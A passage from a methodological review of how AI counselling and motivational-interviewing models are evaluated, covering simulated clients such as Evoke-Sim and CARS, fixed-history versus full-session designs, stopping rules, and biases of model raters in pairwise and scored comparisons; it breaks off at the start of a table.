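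People's judgements of realism also vary across studies. Sabour and colleagues' annotators rated Patient-Ψ clearly more realistic than the four-step client, but the counsellors in Liu and colleagues' study rated the four-step client slightly more realistic. In both studies, raters found the researchers' own simulator the most realistic.

### When an easy client changes the order

An easy client inflates scores, but that alone doesn't change who wins. Suppose s is the score an interviewer would earn with a real client, and b is the bonus it gets because the simulated client is too cooperative. For two interviewers, A and B:

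score of A − score of B = (s_A − s_B) + (b_A − b_B)

If a simulated client's flaws raise both models' scores by the same amount, the better model still wins, so the pairwise comparison still holds. But both scores are too high, so any claim about how good the models are in absolute terms is wrong.

However, the bonus from a talkative client is unlikely to be equal for both interviewers. An interviewer who would have drawn out most of the disclosure anyway has little to gain, because the client has little more to disclose. Suppose A deserves 5 points and B deserves 7. If the client's cooperation adds 3 points to A and 1 to B, both score 8 and the comparison can't separate them. If it adds 4 to A and 1 to B, A wins despite being the weaker interviewer.

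When Fang and colleagues changed the language model that played the patient, the clinician models' scores changed but their ranking stayed broadly the same. This result has limited bearing on counselling, because the test did not vary how hard the patient was to win over.

### Evoke-Sim: a good, a better and a deliberately bad counsellor

The experiment on Evoke-Sim varies the client's behaviour directly. Zhu, Wang and colleagues report it in *Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients*. They built 83 profiles from chats between real smokers and an MI chatbot, and made two clients from each profile. The ordinary client sees its whole profile from the start. The Evoke-Sim client starts with only its background and has to pass through three stages:

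1. **Ambivalence.** The counsellor must draw out at least one reason to change and one barrier within ten client turns.
2. **Change talk.** A classifier labels the client's remarks. The program takes the last ten labels and subtracts the number for sustain talk from the number for change talk. The result, called the change score, must reach 3.
3. **Commitment.** The client is now willing to discuss next steps. The session succeeds if the client then commits to change.

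If Marta worked this way, and six of her last ten labels were change talk and four were sustain talk, her change score would be 2 and she would not yet discuss a plan.

The client reveals at most one new fact per turn, and only if the counsellor asks about that kind of fact. If the counsellor tries to persuade or confront, the client refuses to answer or argues for continuing to smoke. The client also ends the session if the counsellor keeps pressing for a plan during the first two stages, or if sustain talk becomes too dominant.

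Three counsellors talked to both clients. MINA has instructions to persuade and confront, which MI forbids. MIBot's prompt covers reflective listening and drawing out change talk before planning. MI-Evoke adds a procedure that selects an MI technique at each turn. GPT-5.2 played every counsellor and client in all 498 sessions and also gave the MITI scores.

| Measure | Client | MINA | MIBot | MI-Evoke |
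|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions ending in commitment | Ordinary | 89% | 94% | 100% |
| | Evoke-Sim | 0% | 23% | 99% |
| MITI, overall (1–5) | Ordinary | 2.19 | 4.70 | 4.44 |
| | Evoke-Sim | 1.05 | 3.81 | 4.37 |
| MITI, cultivating change talk (1–5) | Ordinary | 3.94 | 4.93 | 4.90 |
| | Evoke-Sim | 1.06 | 3.90 | 4.94 |

The ordinary client committed to change in 89% of its sessions with a counsellor designed to be bad. On this measure, the best and worst counsellors were only 11 percentage points apart with the ordinary client, compared with 99 points with Evoke-Sim. The ordinary client's cooperation narrowed the differences between the three counsellors, but they ranked in the same order with both clients.

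The MITI scores were more robust because they depend on what the counsellor does. Even with the ordinary client, the model rater gave MINA 1.01 out of 5 for partnership. But it also gave MINA 3.94 for cultivating change talk, although MINA persuaded or confronted the client an average of 18.5 times per session. Most likely, the rater credited MINA with the client's own change talk, even though the MITI emphasises the clinician's efforts.

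The ranking did reverse on overall MITI scores, where MIBot beat MI-Evoke with the ordinary client but lost to it with Evoke-Sim. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because MI-Evoke receives information about the simulated client's internal state, such as its current stage, that it would not have with a real smoker. The significance tests for the MITI scores also compare all three counsellors at once, so a significant result could be due to MINA's poor scores. On empathy, MIBot scored higher than MI-Evoke with both clients.

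MINA failed completely with Evoke-Sim largely because the client's rules penalize persuasion and confrontation. The experiment therefore shows that a simulated client can enforce the principles of MI, and that an ordinary one does not. It doesn't show that real smokers would react to MINA as Evoke-Sim does.

The Evoke-Sim client also disclosed information more slowly. With MIBot, it took about 17 turns to reveal a quarter of its motivations, barriers and possible next steps, while the ordinary client took about 5. But both clients made things up. A model rater found facts from outside the profile in 55% of the ordinary client's turns and 47% of the Evoke-Sim client's, compared with 7% of the real smokers' turns. This gap somewhat exaggerates the problem, because the researchers drew the profiles from the smokers' own words.

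### CARS: resistance reshuffles the leaders

*When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "counselor-following" for simulated clients who resist at first and then comply after a few turns, whatever the counsellor does. The paper's own client, CARS, has reasons to resist in its profile, which includes a diagram from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) linking a person's deepest beliefs to the thoughts and reactions they produce in a particular situation. At each turn, the client model checks whether the topic touches one of these beliefs. If the counsellor's response confirms what the client fears, the client becomes defensive or evasive. If the topic touches no such belief, or the counsellor eases the worry, the client cooperates.

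Suppose Marta believes that people notice her only when she has failed. An interviewer who brought up a drinks diary straight away would confirm that belief, and she would close up. Four CBT experts rated how well such resistance fitted the client and the moment, and average scores for the different client models ranged from 3.37 to 4.16 out of 5.

Qin and colleagues tested 19 counselling models with 30 resistant clients and with cooperative clients built like Patient-Ψ. DeepSeek-v3.2 played the clients and scored the sessions pointwise. The table shows some of the scores on the CTRS, a scale of therapist skill in CBT. Qin and colleagues report the resistant scores and the change when resistance is removed. The cooperative scores are the sum of the two.

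| Counselling model | Cooperative clients | Resistant clients |
|---|---|---|
| STREAMS-RG | 9.75 | 8.94 |
| STREAMS-SFT | 9.39 | 7.37 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.52 | 9.33 |
| Gemini-3.1 | 7.62 | 8.60 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 7.13 | 8.33 |
| SoulChat2.0 | 7.06 | 5.39 |
| CAMEL | 6.20 | 4.70 |

The four versions of STREAMS, the researchers' own family of counselling models, took the first four places with cooperative clients, and GPT-5.4 came fifth. With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 came first. All four general-purpose models scored higher when clients resisted, while 14 of the 15 specialised counselling models scored lower.

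The changes in rank were mostly among the top eight models. The same eight held the top places with both kinds of client, but 13 of the 28 pairs among them changed order, about as many as if their second ranking had been random. Some of these swaps may be noise, since there were only 30 clients, but a ranking from one kind of client is clearly more useful for identifying the strong group than for identifying the winner.

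It is harder to say which order is right. Qin and colleagues argue that the general-purpose models did well by avoiding difficult subjects. These models explained psychology and asked for information, which kept clients cooperative in more than 70% of turns and earned high scores from the model rater. Four CBT practitioners then rated six of the models and put STREAMS-RG first. Qin and colleagues say these ratings contradict the model rater's ranking, but none of the six was a general-purpose model, and the model rater had also given STREAMS-RG the highest CTRS score of the six.

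Liu and colleagues provide some independent support for the suspicion. Their counsellors rated how effectively eight models handled resistance, on a scale from 0 to 3, and gave SoulChat2.0 2.14 and GPT-5.1 2.04. In the CARS experiment, the model rater scored GPT-5.4 almost four points above SoulChat2.0. The GPT versions and the clients differ between the studies, but if a gap that large reflected skill with resistant clients, the counsellors should have seen it.

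### Does the client have to be realistic?

One could reply that a simulated client only has to help distinguish good interviewers from bad ones. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a book on simulated users of search engines and similar systems, treats helping to identify the better system as a major criterion for simulators used in evaluation. By that standard, Evoke-Sim could be a good client even if real smokers don't talk the way it does.

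*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) tested the idea on search engines. Four simulated searchers each ranked ten search systems whose true order was known. Zerhoudi measured realism by how hard it was for a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones. He compared each ranking with the true order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. In one dataset, the least realistic searcher produced the most accurate ranking, with a tau of 0.96, while the most realistic searcher's tau was 0.78. Over 48 runs, the correlation between this kind of realism and accuracy was only 0.09.

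However, one of the four simulated searchers clicked on results according to their position on the page and ignored their relevance. It was harder to tell from a real person than the most accurate searcher was, but its ranking was no better than chance, with a tau of −0.07. Some narrower measures of realism did predict accuracy, such as how closely the searcher matched real users in how far down the results it clicked.

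A simulator can therefore differ from real people in many ways and still be useful, as long as it reacts to the quality being tested. In counselling, a simulated client's slang and the length of its answers may matter little, but it needs to open up when the interviewer shows understanding and withdraw when the interviewer pushes. The client that commits to quitting after 18 attempts to persuade or confront it fails to react in this way, as does the searcher that ignores relevance.

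Even a responsive simulator can rank systems unreliably when they are close in quality, as leading language models often are. *AutoSim* (2026), another simulated searcher, ranks search systems much as human assessors do. But among the six systems closest in quality, its rank correlation with the assessors (tau) was 0.87 on one year's data and only 0.33 on another's.

Search researchers also have an answer key, because people have already judged which documents are relevant, but counselling researchers do not. Without an answer key, a simulated client's ability to separate models is little evidence that it ranks them correctly. For example, a client who opened up only to interviewers who used her first name would separate models sharply and consistently, but the ranking would be useless. Evoke-Sim takes its standard from MI theory and CARS takes its from CBT. These are much better standards,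 but each could still penalise an interviewer that helps people in some other way. Sabour and colleagues, by contrast, measured realism but not whether a more realistic client makes for better comparisons of therapist models.

Researchers could easily test a simulated client by adding a deliberately bad interviewer, like MINA, to any comparison. If the bad interviewer wins as many commitments as its rivals, the client is too easy to persuade, however lifelike it sounds. A client that passes this test can still rank two good interviewers wrongly, because rejecting an interviewer who argues and confronts is much easier than choosing between MIBot and MI-Evoke.

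## Making two conversations comparable

A rater's verdict on two transcripts is useful only if the difference between them comes from the interviewers. Researchers form pairs in two ways. In the first, used by ESC-Judge and PsychePass, each interviewer model conducts a full session. In the second, both models receive the same unfinished conversation, called a fixed history, and each writes the next reply, so the rater compares only the two replies. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations with language models, distinguishes the two designs by whether a model's choices affect what it sees next.

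### How one question separates two sessions

Suppose Marta opens both sessions by saying that the doctor is making a fuss about nothing. Model A asks how many glasses she drinks on a normal evening, and she says, "Two, maybe three." Model B asks what she would be doing now if she hadn't had to come, and she says, "Watching my daughter train. It's Thursday." Five messages later, A is asking about weekends, while Marta is telling B about the swimming club.

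From then on, the two models have different tasks, because B has to respond to a mother's guilt and A never gets the chance. This difference is partly a result of what A said, so it is fair to count it against A when comparing full sessions. But it is also partly chance, because there is some randomness in the client model's replies. If B asked the same question in a second session, Marta might say "Nothing much", and B would lose its advantage.

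Giving both models the same fixed conversation history removes this luck. The history could end with the client saying, "Two, maybe three." Model A might reply, "So it varies," and model B, "What makes it a three?" A rater can judge which reply is warmer or better timed, and any number of models or people can reply to the same line. But the conversation stops there, so the rater can't see whether B's question would have led the client to mention an argument with her daughter or only to shrug. Full sessions are therefore better for testing how well a model steers and paces a conversation, and fixed histories are better for testing how well it responds at a given moment.

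### What a fixed history carries with it

*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the earlier conversation affects a model's final answer. It tested general assistants, not counsellors, on whether that answer respected everything a simulated user had said. The study selected cases in which one model passed and another failed, each in its own conversation. When the failing model received the passing model's whole conversation and wrote only the final answer, it passed in 62.5% of cases. When the passing model received the failing model's conversation, it failed in 60.4%. When a model continued one of its own earlier conversations, the result never changed.

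A history from one competitor's session therefore makes the other competitor more likely to get the same result, so the histories should come from neither. The experiment also shows that a fixed history can leave out a lot, since what happened before the final answer often decided the outcome.

In PsychePass, Chen and colleagues use a scripted client, which is a compromise between the two designs. Controlling what the client says can make a test easier. In TurnFlow, models passed 36.5% of cases when the user reacted to them and 43.5% when the user presented the same information through fixed templates.

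Where researchers cut off a conversation history also affects the result. *Mind Companion* (2026) took 320 emotionally charged moments from real therapy sessions but dropped those where the therapist's reply had fewer than 30 characters. This removes small talk, but also moments when the therapist was right to say almost nothing.

Qi (2026), in *When Less Is More*, tested GPT-5.4 at 284 points in Chinese conversations and 300 in Japanese ones where the human counsellor had said something as brief as "I see" so that the client would go on talking. The model never gave such a brief reply when asked only for the next response. When instructed to prefer brief replies while the client was still opening up, it gave them at 97% of the Chinese points and 82% of the Japanese ones. This suggests that it could reply briefly but did not recognise when to do so without the instruction. Fixed histories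 can test this part of pacing if researchers keep such points in.

### HEART: people and models answer the same message

*HEART* (2026) uses fixed histories to compare people and models at emotional support. The histories come from ESConv, a collection of English conversations in which one crowd worker played a person in distress and another, with brief training, played the supporter. The researchers cut off each history at an emotionally charged message, such as "I feel like giving up." They made 280 histories this way, and 20 more in which a language model rewrote the distressed person's messages to be angry or resistant.

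For each history, three people and 16 models each wrote the next reply, in one to three sentences. The human writers, 12 in total, included both crowd workers and clinicians, so they don't represent professional therapists. Five raters, from a pool of 15, judged each pair of replies without knowing who had written them. They had no scoring guide and chose the reply that continued the conversation more naturally and empathically.

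When human raters compared a model's reply with a person's, they preferred the model's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, and called 17.4% a tie. Excluding ties, they preferred the model's reply 57% of the time. Model raters agreed with the human raters on about 79% of pairs and also favoured the models' replies.

In the overall ranking, eight models placed above the best human replies and eight below. The original supporters' replies from ESConv came last, so using them as the human baseline would have made even the weakest model appear to outperform people. GPT-5 came first and Polaris 4.0 second. Polaris is a product of Hippocratic AI, where some of the researchers work.

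Leading models that had outperformed the average human elsewhere only matched the average human on the 20 hostile histories. People more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat reassurances. Twenty histories are too few for a firm conclusion, and nobody knows whether naming the tension would have calmed the client.

### Keeping a real client's words

Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, extended the fixed history to a whole session. They kept all the client's messages and, after the first two exchanges, had a model replace the therapist's messages one at a time. For each replacement, the model saw the original conversation up to that point, including the human therapist's messages, but none of its own earlier replies. Trained coders can score the resulting complete transcript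 with the MITI.

The researchers first tested ten models on 96 handcrafted transcripts, based on training videos and remembered cases. A psychiatrist had rewritten the therapist's lines as well as she could, without time pressure. Eight models scored at least "fair" on all four summary measures. The researchers then tested the best three on 34 real sessions with patients who used alcohol, opioids or other substances.

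| Real sessions | Psychiatrist | Three models |
|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections, as a share of all reflections | 39% | 96–99% |
| Reflections per question | 1.2 | 2.8–8.7 |
| Median words per message | 7 | 27–46 |

All three models also had good global scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist ranked first in 7, although the ranking penalised long messages.

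This lead probably overstates the models' skill. Jha and colleagues point out that "yeah" can be a more helpful reply than a complex reflection, but only the reflection earns credit under the MITI. The psychiatrist also had to run the session live, while the models benefited from the direction the session had already taken.

Keeping the client's words fixed can also make the conversation unnatural. In one session, the psychiatrist asks whether the client's father drank his alcohol undiluted, and the client answers, "No, nothing." In Gemini's version, the therapist remarks that the father's drinking crossed a line for the client, who still answers, "No, nothing," as if rejecting the remark. Gemma 3, which couldn't see its own previous message, began two in a row with "It sounds like witnessing that was incredibly". A coder might mark a model down for either problem, even though the study design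 caused it.

*Virtual Agents for Alcohol Use Counseling* (Steenstra, Nouraei and colleagues, 2024) tested one GPT-4 counsellor with both designs. In 12 transcripts where the client's words were fixed, GPT-4 matched the human counsellors on reflections per question (1.86 against 1.87). Eight people with professional experience of motivational interviewing then played clients in full sessions. They rated the counsellor highly but found that it sometimes assumed they had a drinking problem before asking. It also tended to end the conversation as soon as they accepted a small change, without helping them plan it.

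The frozen transcripts could not have shown these abrupt endings, because the recording determined how long each session lasted. The prompt may have contributed to them by telling GPT-4 to find one step for the coming week and finish within 15 minutes.

### Deciding when a session ends

Full sessions need a stopping rule, and the rule can favour one interviewer. A limit on turns, such as the 20 in ESC-Judge, affects some models more than others. In *DiaCBT* (2025), sessions averaged 6.7 turns with a model that had no counselling training and 12.1 with the researchers' own trained model. The untrained model's messages were about twice as long, so the two produced similar amounts of text. An eight-turn limit would cut off many of the trained model's sessions and leave most of the untrained model's intact.

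With a generous limit, the models may instead continue after the session has naturally ended. For sessions with cooperative clients, Qin and colleagues had a language model cut each transcript at the first natural ending, such as a goodbye or a homework assignment.

Researchers can also let one of the participants decide when to end the conversation. *Roleplaying with Structure* (2025), which generates artificial therapy conversations, lets the therapist model end the session, but only after 15 turns. Ending the session then becomes part of the interviewer's performance.

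*Move by Move* (2026) lets the client decide when to end the conversation, but only after it has sent 40 messages. If the conversation slows, the client has to bring up a new worry or memory. The rule guarantees plenty of material, but it also makes the client refuse when an interviewer tries to close at the right moment before the 40th message.

Liu and colleagues use a separate model to read the conversation after each turn and decide whether to end the session. It can do so when the client accepts a workable suggestion, when the problem seems resolved, or at 50 turns. The criteria are the same for everyone, but an overly agreeable client can make them unfair. If Marta accepts a drinks diary in the sixth message, the session may end before the rater can see whether the advice came too early.

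Some sessions fail altogether. *DischargeBench* (2026), which simulates conversations with patients leaving hospital, ignores any signal to end before ten turns and treats a session that reaches 100 turns as an error. It excludes technical crashes from the scores but reports them separately. This matters because a model that crashed mostly in long, difficult sessions would otherwise benefit from their exclusion.

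### Equal settings and repeated sessions

Madani and Srihari gave every model in ESC-Judge the same technical settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is, and a maximum length for each message. The models' instructions should match too. In their results, models given guidelines based on Hill's framework consistently beat models without them at all three stages, so a comparison in which only one model has such guidelines is largely a test of the prompt.

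*MindEval* (2025) found a similar effect for length. When the researchers told the model rater to penalise interviewers that often wrote more than four sentences, all the scores fell. When they also told the interviewers to be less wordy, the scores recovered. The models could write briefly, so the lower scores reflected their habits more than their ability.

One session per client isn't enough to separate skill from chance, even with equal settings. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, has this limitation because it used only one session for each combination of counsellor and client profile.

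Averages over many cases vary less between runs than results on single cases. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), a test of how well models imitate particular users, ran two GPT-6 models three times on about 2,500 tasks. Two runs of the same model differed by only 1.1 to 2.3 percentage points on average, though results on individual tasks were less stable.

With a limited budget, researchers have to choose between more clients and more sessions per client. Suppose each model meets C clients, K times each. If clients and sessions vary independently, the uncertainty in the model's average score is:

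variance of the average = σ²(client) / C + σ²(session) / (C × K)

Here σ²(client) is how much the model's true score varies from client to client, and σ²(session) is how much its score varies between sessions with the same client. With 100 sessions, the second term is the same whether the model meets 100 clients once or 25 clients four times, but the first term is four times as large with 25 clients. New clients therefore improve a ranking more than repeat sessions do, but some repeats are needed to measure how much scores vary by chance.

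Repeated sessions also can't reproduce the variety of real people. When *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* gave simulated patients the same questionnaire in 50 separate runs, 30% of the combinations of question and test condition got the same score every time.

### Hiding which model is which

If raters know which model wrote a transcript, its reputation may affect their ratings, so researchers remove the models' names and usually vary or swap the order of the transcripts. Raters may still recognize a model by its style.

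Jha and colleagues tested whether readers can tell a model from a person by style. Two addiction psychiatrists read 288 versions of the handcrafted transcripts, in which a psychiatrist, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemma 3 had written the therapist's lines, and guessed whether each therapist was human. They knew that two-thirds of the transcripts had a model as therapist. They were right 56% of the time, which is about what they would have scored by labelling two-thirds of the transcripts "model" at random, and less than the 67% they would have scored by answering "model" every time.

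The psychiatrists labelled 51% of the human versions as a model's work, compared with 57% of Gemini's and 60% of Gemma's, a difference that could be due to chance. They also barely agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.11.

The result applies only to the handcrafted transcripts, where the human therapist had written polished lines of about 20 words. In the real sessions, the psychiatrist typically used seven words and the models 27 or more, so length alone would probably have identified the models. HEART's limit of three sentences makes length less of a clue. In full sessions, a strict limit would also hide a real difference between interviewers, because brevity is part of the skill.

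## How a model rater reaches a verdict, and why it chooses instead of scoring

In most such studies, a language model judges which of two comparable transcripts is better. Its verdict depends partly on whether the researchers ask about one dimension at a time or all of them together, and whether they ask for a choice or a score.

### ESC-Judge: one dimension at a time, in two runs

The nine dimensions of ESC-Judge come from Hill's textbook, but GPT-4o wrote the first draft. Madani and Srihari gave it the chapters on exploration, insight and action and asked for a list of dimensions, each with a definition and examples of the behaviour to look for. They checked the drafts against the book, merged duplicates and sent vague entries back for rewriting. A draft dimension on exploring feelings and thoughts was too broad, so they split it into one for emotional expression and one for thoughts and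 narratives.

Annotators then tried out the dimensions on 50 pairs of conversations. If their agreement (kappa) on a dimension was below 0.5, Madani and Srihari reworded or dropped that dimension. This makes the verdicts more repeatable, but it favours skills that are easy to see in a transcript and could exclude a subtler skill that matters to clients because annotators disagree about it.

The rater is o1-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Each call contains both full transcripts and a plain-language definition of one dimension. The model is instructed to reason first and then answer A, B or tie. Each comparison runs twice, once with each transcript first, and conflicting verdicts count as a tie. Madani and Srihari exclude answers that break the required format. Their experiment compared 15 pairs of interviewers across 25 clients, which makes 375 pairs of transcripts and 6,750 calls.

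For one stage, interviewer A's share of the points against B with client r is:

S(r) = (w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / 3

Each w is A's result on one dimension, which is 1, ½ or 0. The average of S(r) over all clients decides the stage, with ½ as the threshold.

Suppose the rater compares two sessions with Marta on the insight stage:

| Dimension | Run with A first | Run with B first | Result | A's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
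| Building trust first | A | A | A wins | 1 |
| Assessing readiness for insight | A | B | Tie | ½ |
| Gentle challenges and interpretations | B | Tie | Tie | ½ |

A scores 2/3, or 0.67, with Marta. If A ties one dimension and loses two with a second client, it scores 1/6, or 0.17. The average is 0.42, so B is the preferred interviewer for insight. The rule requires no minimum margin, so an average of 0.51 makes A the preferred interviewer just as 0.90 does.

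When both runs name a winner, the tie rule gives the same score as averaging them, since a win and a loss average to ½. The scores differ when only one run names a winner, as for gentle challenges in the table. Averaging would give A ¼ of a point there, because one run favoured B and the other was a tie. The tie rule gives A ½, which discards weak evidence that B was better.

A tie can therefore mean either that the rater found no difference or that its answer changed when the order of the transcripts was reversed. In the second case, more runs might reveal a preference. Madani and Srihari suggest using more runs and larger raters to make the verdicts more consistent.

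Model raters also differ over when to call a tie. In *MindTailor*, any two of the three model raters gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of comparisons. When neither called a tie, they agreed on 82% to 91%. Much of their disagreement therefore came from one rater calling a tie when the other didn't. A study that counts ties as half a point may find a smaller gap between two interviewers with one rater than with another, even if both raters favor the same interviewer.

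### PsychePass: twelve dimensions in one call

For PsychePass, Chen and colleagues ask DeepSeek-R1 about all twelve dimensions at once. The prompt contains excerpts from both sessions and a description of each dimension. Headings in the transcript show which passages test a particular skill. The model must give a verdict and a short reason for every dimension, then an overall verdict.

In one example, a rater compares two models on discernment, the ability to notice an unspoken need. The client feels that she isn't good enough, and she keeps a spreadsheet that scores potential partners, none of whom has ever qualified. Model A remarks on her specific requirements and asks how she would feel if she never found someone who met them. Model B asks whether her low opinion of herself and her high standards for others might be connected. The rater prefers B because it found the link, while A responded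 only to what the client had said.

Judging all dimensions in a single call takes much less computing than making a separate call for each. The main tournament produced 57,600 verdicts from 4,800 comparisons, so separate calls would have multiplied the number of calls by twelve. The risk of a single call is a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every specific judgement. When the rater reaches the ninth dimension, its eight earlier verdicts are part of the text it is continuing. Separate calls keep those verdicts out of the text, though the rater can still form a general impression from the transcripts.

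Chen and colleagues tested whether the twelve dimensions all measure the same thing by counting the matches in which one model won on every dimension. These occurred mainly between models of very different strength, and typically made up less than 10% of matches between models of similar rank. Chen and colleagues conclude that each dimension provides an independent and valid judgement.

The count rules out a rater that simply writes the same verdict twelve times, but it doesn't establish independence. If two models were equally good and the rater judged each dimension independently, without ties, the chance of a one-sided match would be:

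2 × (½)¹² ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

Even if one model had a 60% chance of winning each dimension, its chance of winning them all would be only about 0.2% if the verdicts were independent. To reach 10%, it would need a chance of more than 80% on every dimension, and the two models could then hardly be called similar in rank. Even a rate of a few per cent would therefore mean that the verdicts tend strongly to favour the same model. Some of that is legitimate, because an interviewer who understands the client well should do better on several skills, but the count can't separate this from a halo effect.

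Chen and colleagues publish separate ratings for each dimension. The twelve models' ratings range from 21 to 166 for therapeutic technique and from 20 to 171 for handling trauma, but no model's two ratings differ by more than 11 points, so the second rating adds little information to the first. The empathy ratings follow a different pattern, with PsyLLM, a specialised counselling model that came seventh overall, rated above GPT-5.2, which came first (139 against 131).

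The ranking for diversity of language differs most from the overall ranking. DeepSeek-V3.2 came sixth overall but has the highest diversity rating, 180, while third-placed Claude Opus 4.5 has 92. Chen and colleagues describe measuring diversity with a formula that counts distinct word sequences, so this difference is poor evidence that the model rater can judge the dimensions separately. A better test would have the same rater judge the same pairs in one call and again in twelve, and count how many verdicts change.

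### The case for a choice

Madani and Srihari give three reasons for asking raters which transcript is better. Choosing is easier than scoring, it doesn't require raters to agree on what a 3 or a 4 means, and it resembles the decision someone deploying a model has to make. *Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining several model raters, cites earlier research in which choices tended to be more stable than scores and closer to human judgements. Chen and colleagues add that scores often cluster in a narrow range. If a rater gives both of Marta's sessions 4 out of 5, a team can't use those scores to choose between the interviewers.

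*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) measured how much information such clustering loses. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses in two ways, by scoring each response separately from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, despite the fine scale. In 3,662 of these tied pairs, one response was better by the reference standard. When GPT-5 compared those pairs directly, it chose a winner in 97.9% of cases and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% where the true difference was small to 94.1% where it was large.

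So the model could often tell two responses apart even when its scores did not separate them. But a rater may pick a winner even when neither response is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared scores and choices from two smaller raters, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On a ten-point scale, the scores of two responses differed by an average of 0.19 points for one rater and 0.36 for the other. Both raters still picked winners when they had to choose, but on many questions where the scores were almost equal, the winner changed from run to run.

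The two findings are consistent if choices between closely matched interviewers contain a weak signal and a lot of noise. A rater that is right 66% of the time is unreliable on a single pair, but over 25 clients the majority of its verdicts would favour the better interviewer about 95% of the time, provided that its errors were independent. If the errors had a common cause, such as a bias towards quick plans, adding clients would not help. The low tie rate in PsychePass, under 5% on most dimensions, is weak evidence that the rater can distinguish the models, because a rater that guessed would also produce few ties. Chen and colleagues instead interpret the low rate as a sign that the dimensions discriminate between models.

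A rater that chooses between two models at a time can also contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Scores can't form such a cycle because numbers always have an order. *Who can we trust?* describes these cycles as a pervasive problem in comparisons by model raters.

### When inflated scores reverse the order

Model raters tend to be generous. Having them choose between two interviewers is safer than having them score each one if they are equally generous to both, because the excess then cancels, as it does when a client is equally easy on both. A rater that is more generous to one interviewer can still bias the comparison.

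*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, by Keita Kiuchi and colleagues, provides data to check this assumption. In the August 2026 version, 15 counselling experts and four model raters scored 18 Japanese sessions in which one language model counselled another about problems at work. Eight to ten experts rated each session from 1 to 5 on four dimensions adapted from the MITI and on overall quality. The model raters scored each session three times, with a separate call for each dimension.

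All four model raters scored overall quality far higher than the experts did, by an average of 1.17 points for Claude Opus 4.8, 1.37 for Fable 5, 1.53 for GPT-5.5 and 1.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini gave a perfect 5 in every run to all six sessions in which Claude 3 Opus was the counsellor, so its overall scores could not be used to rank those sessions.

The size of the excess depended on the counsellor. In six sessions, GPT-4-turbo had a one-line instruction to be a supportive and encouraging counsellor. In another six, the same model had a structured prompt that required two reflections before each question and set out seven questions in a fixed order. The average scores for overall quality were:

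| Rater | One-line instruction | Structured prompt | Advantage of the structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | +0.83 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | −0.06 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | −0.47 |

The experts clearly preferred the counsellor with the structured prompt, scoring it 0.83 points higher than the one with the one-line instruction. Three of the four model raters put the two in the opposite order, although Claude Opus 4.8 did so by only 0.06. Fable 5, for example, scored the one-line sessions about two points higher than the experts did, but the structured sessions only 0.75 points higher. That difference of about 1.3 points was large enough to reverse the experts' order.

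The raters' comments suggest a reason. The model raters often gave credit for a respectful tone, an orderly conversation and quick progress to a plan. The experts complained of directive counselling, shallow reflection of feelings and missed chances to develop the client's own reasons for change. Having raters choose instead of score removes differences in how strictly they use a scale, but a model that values quick planning will probably still favour it when choosing.

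Fable 5's overall scores reversed the experts' order. Running the rater again would not have exposed this problem, because the scores were fairly repeatable, with an ICC of 0.81 for a single run.

On three specific dimensions, however, all four model raters, like the experts, rated the structured prompt higher: cultivating change talk, partnership and empathy. Gemini exaggerated the difference in partnership, with a gap of 2.92 points compared with the experts' 1.11. A comparison by dimension would thus have given the experts' order on these three, while an overall verdict might well have reversed it. This is a strong practical argument for judging dimensions separately, as ESC-Judge does, and for not combining its three stages into one score.

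The evidence is limited because there were only six sessions per counsellor, the experts had no shared training in using the scales, and Kiuchi and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between transcripts. A direct comparison could have produced a different result, particularly if seeing both sessions together had helped the rater notice the missing reflections.

### When the order survives

In *Mind Companion*, inflated scores did not change the ranking. Eleven mental health professionals, nearly all licensed therapists or psychiatrists, and a model rater, o3-mini, scored the same ten pairs of replies. Each pair had one reply from the therapist in a real session and one from GPT-5.2.

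| Source of the replies | Professionals (1–7) | Model rater (1–7) | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human therapist | 3.52 | 4.47 | +0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.30 | 6.65 | +1.35 |

The model rater again inflated scores unequally, raising GPT-5.2's more than the therapists'. This did not change the order, because the professionals also rated GPT-5.2 higher, by 1.78 points. With a gap that wide, a rater can make large errors and still get the order right, but leading interviewer models are rarely so far apart. The model rater's scores correlated with the professionals' at 0.72 to 0.86, depending on the dimension. Part of this correlation probably comes from the same wide gap, since any rater that placed GPT-5.2's replies above the therapists' would show some agreement. Ten pairs are also too few to establish how often a model rater gets the order right.

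*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, based on 1,000 messages from people seeking help, each with one human reply and nine replies from language models. Three experts with psychiatric training and four model raters scored the replies from 1 to 5 on seven attributes, which produced 70,000 ratings from each model rater and 70,000 from the experts. Badawi and colleagues then calculated two versions of the ICC. One measures whether raters put the nine models in the same order, ignoring any constant difference in how generously they score. The other also requires the scores themselves to match.

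| Attribute | Average inflation | ICC for order | ICC for matching scores |
|---|---|---|---|
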